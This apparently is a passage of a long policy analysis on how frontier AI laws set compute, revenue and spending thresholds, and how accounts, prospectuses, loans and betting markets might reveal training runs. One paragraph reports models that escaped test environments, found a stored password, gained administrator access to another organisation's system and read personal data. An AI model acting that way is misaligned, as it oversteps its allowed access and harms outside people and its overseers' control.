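California's SB 53 dropped the cost test and reserved its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. In the same round of changes, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee justifies having two tiers on the grounds that better-resourced developers can take on more duties. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* similarly describes the upper tier as aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers".

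On that reasoning, a revenue cutoff of $500 million looks rather high. A company with $300 million in annual revenue could pay for a $139 million run with less than half a year's revenue. The earlier version of the act would have placed that company in the upper tier, but the act as passed does not.

Revenue is easy to establish because bookkeepers record it continuously, auditors check it, and most companies know well before the year ends whether they will pass $500 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a stake in the matter because it invests in AI start-ups, prefers revenue to compute or training cost in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup* argues that revenue reflects real-world use and that a company successful in the market can probably pay for lawyers.

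The firm also acknowledges a difficult case, a company with few employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million in about 15 months, and worries that California's law would put such a company in the same category as Google and Meta. The firm overstates the problem, because most fast-growing software companies never train a model above 10^26 FLOP and so aren't covered by SB 53. A run rate is also a projection, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If monthly sales rose evenly from nothing to $41.7 million over 15 months, sales for the last twelve months would total only about $317 million.

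The more serious fault is that last year's revenue is no evidence about this year's run. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion from investors in 2026 and sells nothing. It starts a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2027, releases the model in September and takes in $700 million in revenue by the end of December. California treats it as a small developer throughout 2027 and moves it to the upper tier in January 2028, eleven months after the run began and more than three months after the model's release.

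A revenue cutoff can also cover large companies that do little AI work. A supermarket group with $50 billion in sales would enter the upper tier with its first model above 10^26 FLOP, while a specialist laboratory with $400 million in sales could train ten such models and remain outside it. Without the compute cutoff, a revenue test would cover every large retailer, bank and oil company in the state.

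Adding up affiliates' revenue stops a developer from avoiding the cutoff by moving sales into a sister company, but the total depends on how sales within the group are counted. Suppose a laboratory charges its parent $300 million for access to a model, and the parent sells products built on it to the public for $350 million. Consolidated accounts, which cancel internal sales, show $350 million. Adding the two companies' separate revenues gives $650 million. SB 53's definition refers to what the companies "collectively had", which doesn't settle which method applies. Under the second method, the parent could move the total to either side of the $500 million cutoff by changing the internal price.

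### Research spending and the case for regulating companies

A laboratory with no customers still has to pay for chips and researchers, so a spending cutoff can cover developers that a revenue cutoff would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for a spending cutoff in a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025. Dean Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and do not derive it from any estimate of risk.

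The proposal follows from a broader claim that the law should regulate frontier companies rather than individual models. Part of the argument is that compute is a weak proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the definition of training compute to become harder to apply. If a covered model designs a better architecture, and the developer uses it to train a much smaller model, it is unclear whether the smaller model should also be covered, or whether the models it then helps to design should be. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

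They also don't think lawmakers can avoid this difficulty by using dangerous abilities themselves as the trigger. Experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Nor do they think rules on how people use AI would work better, because a user can hardly detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

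The paper is most persuasive about risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be no safer than one large model.

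American law already treats some industries this way. Regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions, with duties that depend on size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve medicines one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers.

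If a reporting rule applies to companies, nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at fixed intervals on the abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report separately before any decision likely to increase abilities greatly. An authority could also ask the company for a list of all its large training runs, including those below 10^26 FLOP.

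That gain comes from what the company has to report, though, so a law with a different trigger could achieve it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a statute could apply to any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, or spent $100 million on the computation for one, and then regulate the whole company. They consider this a sensible intermediate step that would keep some drawbacks of a compute cutoff. Their case for regulating companies is therefore stronger than their case for using research budgets to decide which companies to regulate.

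### What counts as research spending

Research spending is also hard to define. American companies record research and development as an expense, but the total doesn't separate AI from other research, or one kind of AI from another. The sample statute counts research aimed at models with broad, human-like reasoning. An online retailer with a $3 billion machine-learning budget, most of it for product recommendations and warehouse robots, would have to decide how much of its shared research staff to count toward general-purpose models. One allocation might give $900 million and another $1.1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, but accountants have as much room for judgement in allocating these expenses as engineers have in counting FLOP.

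The accounting for chips makes the largest difference to the spending total. A separate draft statute by Ball counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures" (GAAP is the standard American accounting rules) that are predominantly attributable to frontier AI research. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips for training and pays its researchers $300 million a year. If the accounts spread the cost of the chips evenly over five years, the annual expense is $600 million for chips and $900 million in total, which is below a $1 billion cutoff. Counting the full purchase upfront gives $3.3 billion in the first year and $300 million in the second.

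Even an agreed spending total is a poor guide to the size of any particular run. At $2 a chip-hour and the slower speed in the table, a developer that puts 10% of a $1 billion budget into its largest run reaches 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while one that puts in 40% reaches 2.9 × 10^26. The rest of the budget may go on small experiments, salaries or data. A spending cutoff identifies a company worth questioning, but the authority still has to ask what it is training.

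A spending cutoff can apply earlier than a revenue cutoff because the sample statute counts planned spending. A laboratory that raises $2 billion in December and budgets $1.2 billion for the following year comes under the rule in January, before it has trained anything. Budgets are internal documents and easy to understate, so a developer might budget $950 million to stay under the cutoff and then overspend. It would then come under the rule through the test on the previous year's actual spending, up to a year late.

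The first of two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan address is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities so that none exceeds $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise, and banking rules take common control into account. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to notice. This answer seems right for subsidiaries of one parent, but it works less well for partners that don't control each other. If a laboratory spends $600 million and a cloud company with a 20% stake in it spends $900 million on the same project, neither exceeds $1 billion. Ball's draft treats 25% of the voting interests as control, so it would not combine their spending on the basis of the stake alone.

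Ball and Ramakrishnan find the other objection more troubling. If dangerous abilities spread, companies far behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and a billion-dollar cutoff would miss them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still create risks and need separate supervision, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work without close international coordination. The objection therefore still applies to using spending as the only trigger, which would miss a developer that matches a two-year-old frontier run for $9 million.

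### The proposals of 2026

Three federal proposals from the summer of 2026 combine compute and money in different ways.

| Proposal and tier | Training compute | Financial test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI-derived revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research and development | One year |
| Great American AI Act draft: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in gross revenue | Previous calendar year |
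| Great American AI Act draft: large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in gross revenue | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |

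The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has two financial tests, and a developer needs to meet only one to come under the rules. A laboratory with capital but no sales qualifies once it spends $1 billion a year on research, and a profitable developer with a modest research budget qualifies through its sales. Counting only AI-derived revenue excludes businesses such as supermarket groups, but the framework doesn't define the term. When a search company uses a model to choose which advertisements to show, the AI-derived share of its advertising revenue could be anywhere from zero to most of it. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

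The financial tests also weaken David Sacks's objection to a 10^25 cutoff. A start-up could train a model above 10^25 FLOP for $14 million, at $2 a chip-hour. If the draft bill that Sacks attributed to Anthropic keeps the framework's conditions, that start-up would have no duties until its AI revenue or research budget reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Great American AI Act began as a discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It kept the states' 10^26 cutoff and $500 million tier, but ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that even the lower tier required more than $50 million in gross revenue, counting affiliates. The state laws have no such floor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the draft, a laboratory with revenue below that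 floor could have spent $5 billion of investors' money on a frontier model without having to report even the theft of its parameters. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who later started the research company Safe Superintelligence.

Obernolte and Trahan responded to criticism of the draft with a shorter bill in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the revenue floor for basic duties, so every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish model reports and report incidents. Large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, roughly five companies by the blog post's count, must have a federally licensed organisation assess whether their precautions are adequate. Representative Scott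 Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that tying coverage to substantial research investment spares smaller innovators.

The bill applies its dollar thresholds to 36-month totals that include affiliates, recalculated on the first day of every month. The thresholds are therefore lower than they look beside those in the other proposals. A billion dollars over three years averages $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Anthropic's framework, and $50 million in revenue averages under $17 million a year. The monthly calculation also removes most of the lag in a calendar-year test.

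Spending counts when a company pays or incurs it, whatever the accounting treatment, so the developer that bought $3 billion of chips for training could not spread them over five years to stay below the threshold. The definition covers AI development of any kind. A carmaker that spent $400 million a year on driver-assistance software would pass $1 billion in three years, although it would become a large developer only if it also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, which creates a poor incentive for a safety law, because a developer at $980 million would cross the threshold by adding $30 million of safety testing.

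*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the bill as a fix for the loophole, but the bill closes it only for the lowest tier. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a month from January 2027, starts selling in January 2028 and takes in $5 million a month. Its spending reaches $1 billion at the end of October 2027. Its revenue doesn't exceed $50 million until the end of November 2028, so it becomes a large developer on 1 December 2028, after spending $2.3 billion. It then has at least 90 days to publish a framework.

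Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise supports the bill, objects that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and still not count as very large. It would not count as large either. King wants developers to enter the top tier by passing either the revenue test or the spending test. This would close the gap, but it would also cover some companies needlessly. A bank with $20 billion in sales that trained a single model for $139 million would face the same assessment as the leading laboratories. Keeping the spending tests and dropping the revenue tests would cover the laboratory without covering the bank.

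The bill's rule on affiliates also needs fixing. It describes control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is surely a drafting error, but a company could use it to stay below the cutoff by splitting its spending with such a subsidiary.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill requires this official to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which let a developer do more with the same FLOP or the same dollar and are therefore reasons to lower the thresholds. King makes this point about the compute cutoff, and it applies equally to the spending tests. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, but its effect is much smaller than that of the falling price of computation.

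The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, which would let them change the thresholds.

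## Reading accounts, prospectuses and debt documents for signs of a run

Financial cutoffs rely on figures that companies already compile for their investors, and listed companies have to publish many of them. Anyone can therefore search accounts, prospectuses and debt documents for signs of large training runs without waiting for a new law. These documents are a good guide to which companies could pay for a very large run, but they rarely mention a particular run, because securities law bases disclosure requirements on what matters to investors.

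### What companies must tell investors

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. Companies must answer the questions on certain forms at certain times, and they must not leave out material facts if the omission would make their answers misleading. They do not have to publish every material fact as soon as it arises.

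| Document | When it appears | What it contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Audited accounts, including total research expense; main risks; material future payments | Spending on each project |
| Quarterly report | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts; material changes since the annual report | Spending on each project |
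| Prospectus | Before a public sale of shares or bonds | Audited accounts; business plan; main risks; material contracts | Contract terms that are both confidential and immaterial |
| Notice of a major contract | Four business days after signing | Parties and main terms, if the contract is material and outside the ordinary course of business | Routine purchases of computing |
| Bond documents | Before the sale | A prospectus if the public can buy; otherwise whatever large investors ask for | Private offerings never reach the public |
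| Credit rating report | When an agency issues or reviews a rating | The agency's opinion on whether the borrower will repay, with reasons | Confidential figures that the borrower gave the agency |

Accounts filed to these deadlines come too late for early warning. If the company in the earlier example is listed and starts its run on 1 February 2027, its first accounts covering any of the run are due around the middle of May. By then the European Commission should have had the company's notice for three months, and the accounts will show only a larger total for research.

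A contract notice arrives much faster, but an AI developer buys computing all the time and can often treat even a huge purchase as ordinary business that needs no notice. The exception is a contract on which the business substantially depends, and the company's lawyers have to judge whether a contract meets that test. No law requires a company to seek a credit rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. A rating is an opinion about repayment, and a company could get the same one with or without a large run under way.

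Materiality also depends on the size of the company. At $3 a chip-hour and the slower chip speed used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $208 million. Accountants often use 5% of a figure as a rough first test of materiality, although the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have warned since 1999 against relying on it alone. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year, the run is 21% of spending and hard to leave unexplained. For Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, it is 2.3% of that amount. A run of a given size therefore gets harder to see in the accounts as the developer grows, even though an authority most wants to hear from the largest developers.

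### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, to the SEC on 1 June 2026. American law allows companies to submit drafts confidentially, and the public version followed 21 weeks later, on 26 October. Reuters saw the draft in September and reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Business Standard, 2026) that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

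The public version shows more clearly where the money went. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude from the $8.95 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Total research and development expense, which is mostly computing, was about five times its level a year earlier.

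The $5.93 billion is the closest available figure for research computing, but it is an outsider's estimate that combines training with staff use of Claude at work. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and customers. An authority trying to apply a research-spending cutoff would face the same problem.

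The purchase commitments in the prospectus give more warning, because Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts these commitments, which exclude leases, at about $314 billion, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025. An official who saw that increase would know that Anthropic expected to have far more computing capacity in 2027 and 2028.

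The first public version of Anthropic's IPO filing left the total for its commitments blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out. Reuters had reported at least $518 billion from the confidential draft, and Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the public version to get $782 billion to $807 billion. In an amended version on 2 November, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that about $70 billion is due within 12 months.

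The gap between the outsiders' total and Anthropic's is larger than it looks. Anthropic's $895.4 billion leaves out two deals with no fixed price that Tom's Hardware had counted: $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and over $20 billion for AMD's. Without them, the named deals come to about $637 billion, so well over $200 billion of Anthropic's total must have come from contracts that the first version did not name, or from new and larger ones since. Even a careful reader of a 335-page filing could not have worked out how much computing the company had ordered.

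Only one training run seems to have mattered enough to investors to be mentioned individually. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of the parameters. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, which explains why the delay is listed among the risks. NDTV reports no FLOP count or cost for the run, and none of the spending figures can be tied to it, so an authority would learn little beyond the run's existence.

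The same part of the filing describes four models that got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. These incidents apparently did too little harm to require a report under SB 53, but securities law gave the company a reason to describe them. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. That case was against Google's parent, Alphabet, over a flaw that had exposed users' data.

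The interests of investors and the public overlap only partly, though. Suppose thieves copy the parameters of a three-year-old model that brings in $5 million a year for a company with $30 billion in revenue. The model may still be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the lost sales are immaterial, so the company will tell investors about the theft only if it expects a scandal or a lawsuit.

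### From dollars to FLOP

A reader who has a figure for research computing can turn it into a quantity of computation by running the earlier cost formula backwards:

FLOP bought = spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × useful FLOP per second per chip

A developer's accounts would look the same whether it spent its research computing budget on one large training run or many small ones. Suppose the accounts show $10 billion of research computing. At $3 a chip-hour, this pays for about 3.3 billion chip-hours, which deliver 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip. The developer could have used this for a single run, 48 runs of 10^26 FLOP, 480 runs of 10^25 FLOP that all stay below the American states' cutoff, or many thousands of small experiments.

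Better information about chips would not help much. At a price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour and a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second, the total lies between 3.6 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, a fivefold range. An official could narrow that range by asking a few cloud companies about prices, but would still not know how the developer had divided the total.

On the assumptions above, the $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in six months buys about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 28 runs of 10^26. But McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about 3% of that half-year's research computing. Nobody could have guessed from the accounts that the models were this small, since the spending if anything suggests much larger ones.

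The start of a large run need not show up as a jump in spending, because Anthropic records the cost of computing capacity as it becomes available, however it is then used. If Anthropic moves 100,000 chips from answering customers to training a model, its total computing cost stays the same. Only the split between the cost of serving customers and research changes, and outsiders don't know how Anthropic calculates that split.

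A jump in costs can also have a cause other than a training run. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. The company said that customers wanted more computing than it had, and that it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Someone looking for training runs might well have taken the increase for the start of a very large one. Such purchases also make commitments less useful as an early warning, because the company does not arrange these purchases a year in advance.

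**Accounts are much better for ruling out a run than for detecting one.** A run can't use more computation than its developer bought in total. If a company's audited accounts show that it spent $50 million on computing in a year, it could have bought about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at $3 an hour with the slower chips, or 9 × 10^25 at $2 an hour with the faster ones. The accounts therefore all but rule out a run of 10^26 that year, though not one of 10^25. An authority with a list of 200 companies that work on AI could probably rule out most of them this way in an afternoon.

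The ceiling holds only if the accounts include everything the developer used. A parent company or investor may supply chips free or below cost, and the spending then appears in someone else's accounts.

### When another company owns the chips

Even developers that pay the full price often rent chips that another company bought with borrowed money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes a series of such deals. In the first, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic's prospectus became public.

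In Big Sky, the borrower also owns the chips, Broadcom backs the debt, and Anthropic decides what to train. If a parent company instead sells bonds and lends the money to a subsidiary that buys chips and rents them to a model developer, the borrower, the chip owner and the developer are three separate parties. The bondholders' documents may then describe the debt in great detail but not what runs on the chips.

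Each party's accounts show a different part of such a deal, so a reader who combines them can easily count the same chips more than once. Suppose the borrower owes $35 billion, the guarantor has promised to cover $30 billion of that debt, and the developer has agreed to pay $45 billion in rent over five years. Adding the three figures gives $110 billion for chips that cost $35 billion.

Under American accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only once the tenant can use the equipment. Until then, the tenant describes it in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for computing and infrastructure, rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion at the end of June 2026. The notes are therefore the first place to look for next year's training capacity.

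Financial regulators also have trouble following these arrangements. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports the Bank's estimate that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank put these companies' combined debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. It blamed part of the opacity on special-purpose companies like the one in Big Sky, which rely on leases, purchase agreements and guarantees from larger firms. These commitments make it hard to judge what the larger firms may eventually have to pay.

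"Circular" means that money returns to its source. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia has guaranteed the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, and that some private credit funds have become choosier about which data centres they will finance.

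The Bank is worried that losses could spread through the financial system, and its warning is not evidence that anyone is using these structures to hide training runs. Companies have ordinary reasons to use them, such as protecting their credit ratings. But if a central bank with economists, supervisory powers and a professional interest in these debts finds them opaque, a small AI office reading the same public documents is unlikely to trace many clusters to the models trained on them.

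### Developers that publish no accounts

OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, and other developers may never list. Private companies can raise money from large investors without publishing a prospectus or annual accounts. Outsiders then have to look for signs of a training run in the documents of companies the developer deals with.

A supplier's prospectus can reveal how much computing capacity a developer is buying. SpaceX, which rents out chips, published its prospectus in 2026, months before Anthropic did. The document showed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, according to a CNBC report relayed by Your AI Reference (2026). At $3 a chip-hour and the slower speed, the contract buys about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a month. SpaceX had to disclose the contract, whatever Anthropic preferred, because it was important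 to SpaceX's investors. But either side could end it on 90 days' notice, so counting three years of payments would have overstated the capacity Anthropic was sure to receive.

Investors' accounts are less informative. In autumn 2025 Microsoft, which held 27% of OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its quarterly net income by $3.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Dividing that reduction by Microsoft's stake suggests that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in the quarter. The estimate ignores tax and assumes that Microsoft's share of the losses equalled its stake. It also combines computing, salaries, revenue and everything else. Alphabet reported a $10.7 billion gain on its investments that autumn and attributed part of it to an unnamed private company, which people familiar with the matter identified as Anthropic.

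Amazon's quarterly report contains a more useful detail. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, notes that Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing. A reader could use drawings on it to estimate roughly when new chips arrived. Other companies' accounts are unlikely to get much closer to the start date of a run, and the drawings would not show what Anthropic did with the chips.

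Training runs by developers inside large groups are just as hard to spot. The accounts of Google's group also cover search, YouTube and a cloud business, so a $208 million run does not stand out in them. A foreign developer that sells no securities in the United States may not appear in American filings unless an American supplier or investor mentions it.

### What a false statement costs

When a listed company publishes a figure, there are good reasons to believe it. Auditors check the annual totals. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the annual and quarterly reports, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for knowingly and wilfully certifying a false one. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, and can recover up to the offering price. In an offering worth tens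 of billions of dollars, the potential liability far exceeds SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

The documents are therefore well suited to deciding which companies to question. An official could use the audited totals to identify companies that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, and could compare a developer's answers about its computing with what it has told its shareholders. If a developer reported $6 billion of research computing to investors but told the official it owned only a few hundred chips, the official could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

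The penalties do much less to prevent omissions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The law on prospectuses is stricter and also covers the omission of facts that the SEC's forms require, but no form has an item on training runs. A company that truthfully reports spending $10 billion on research computing can therefore leave out a 10^27 FLOP training run included in that total, as long as the run is not material to its investors.

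## What loan terms and betting odds say about a project

When a training run can't be found in a developer's accounts, loan terms and betting odds can provide other evidence. Banks that finance a project and bettors who trade on its outcome both risk money on their estimates, and each may know something that no public filing contains. But they profit in different ways, so loan terms and betting odds can suggest quite different things about the same project.

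### Three projects and two prices

A creditor gets its money back with interest if a project succeeds, and gets no more than that however well the project does. It therefore studies how often things go wrong and how badly:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default

A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a bettor cares only about how likely the event is. If the contract trades at 90 cents, traders collectively treat the event as roughly 90% likely.

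Suppose a borrower owes a creditor $8 billion and can repay only from the value of its project. The table shows three possible projects, each with a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of going badly.

| Project | Value if it goes well | Value if it goes badly | Creditor's expected loss | Bet on at least $8 billion | Bet on at least $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 billion | $7 billion | 1.25% | 0.90 | 0 |
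| B | $12 billion | $2 billion | 7.5% | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | $50 billion | $7 billion | 1.25% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If A goes badly, the creditor recovers $7 billion and loses $1 billion, or 12.5% of the debt. With a 10% chance of that happening, the expected loss is 1.25%. If B goes badly, the creditor loses $6 billion, or 75%, so the same 10% chance gives an expected loss of 7.5%. Ignoring the safe interest rate and any reward for risk, the creditor would lend $7.9 billion today for A's promise to repay $8 billion, but only $7.4 billion for B's. The bet on $8 billion has the same price for both projects because it pays nothing whether the project falls slightly short or is nearly worthless.

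C may be the project that a safety regulator would most want to know about. A model could be worth $50 billion because it is far more capable than anyone planned, though it could also just be popular. The creditor would lend to A and C on the same terms, since it collects $8 billion whether the project is worth $12 billion or $50 billion. Shareholders keep whatever remains after the debt, so their expected payoff is $3.6 billion from A and $37.8 billion from C.

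A bet on at least $40 billion also identifies C, but only if someone thinks to write it. People do write such contracts about companies. For example, PredictMarketCap, which collects betting prices, listed one, with $229,000 traded, on whether OpenAI would be worth more than $1.2 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market.

### Estimates of cost, date and size

The same difference appears when a creditor and a bettor judge a developer's plans. Suppose a developer expects a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to cost about $1 billion. A bet that the run will cost more than $1 billion pays the same at $1.01 billion as at $10 billion. A creditor can ignore the smaller overrun, but the larger one may bankrupt the borrower.

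Research on computing projects shows how much those two views can differ. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 projects from companies and American government agencies. The median project cost almost exactly its estimate, but projects on average cost 1.8 times their estimates. A bet paying $1 if a project from this sample went over budget would therefore have been worth about 50 cents, while paying for all the projects, if their budgets were equal, would have taken 80% more money than planned.

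The mean is high because of a few terrible projects. About a tenth of the sample cost more than double the estimate, and for these Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme values are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve:

share of doubled projects that reach x times their estimate = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

By this formula, projects that reach twice their estimated cost end up costing 8.7 times the estimate on average, and about 12% of them reach ten times the estimate. The data contained more overruns beyond tenfold than the formula predicts.

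These were mostly small projects, with a median estimate of $0.7 million. The largest proportional overrun was on office software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The sample leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data, so the true record is probably worse. Training runs differ from office systems, partly because a developer that has reserved chips at a fixed price knows its largest cost in advance. The numbers are useful here mainly as evidence that the chance of an overrun can be a poor guide to its size.

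A creditor also can't rely on the average overrun, because when a few extreme cases drive the mean, it can change a great deal from one sample to the next. In an earlier sample of 1,471 projects, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* found an average overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average.

Large projects of all kinds do badly against their plans. Bent Flyvbjerg's database contains more than 16,000 projects from over 160 countries, including dams, motorways and Olympic Games, according to his co-author Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both. So a bet that a large project will miss at least one of its targets would usually win, but it would give very little information about how serious the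 miss would be.

Delay affects creditors and bettors differently. If the developer has borrowed $8 billion at 8% interest, each extra day before it can earn revenue costs about $1.8 million in interest, and six extra months cost $320 million. A bet that the run will finish by 1 September loses its whole value if the run finishes on 2 September.

A lender notices that a training run has grown when someone has to pay for the extra computation. If the run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP at the same prices, the developer needs another $1 billion and may have to ask the lender for it. But if better training methods make the model twice as capable at the same cost, the developer needs no more money, and the loan becomes slightly safer.

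### What a lender can see and change

A lender to a large project can demand the budget, building contracts, chip orders and leases before it commits any money. It often hires an independent engineer to judge whether the design and timetable are realistic, and pays out the loan in instalments as the engineer confirms progress. For a data centre, the engineer would check the power supply, the cooling and the delivery of chips. These checks give the lender better evidence about when a cluster will be ready than a bettor can usually get, but no evidence about what a model trained there will be able to do.

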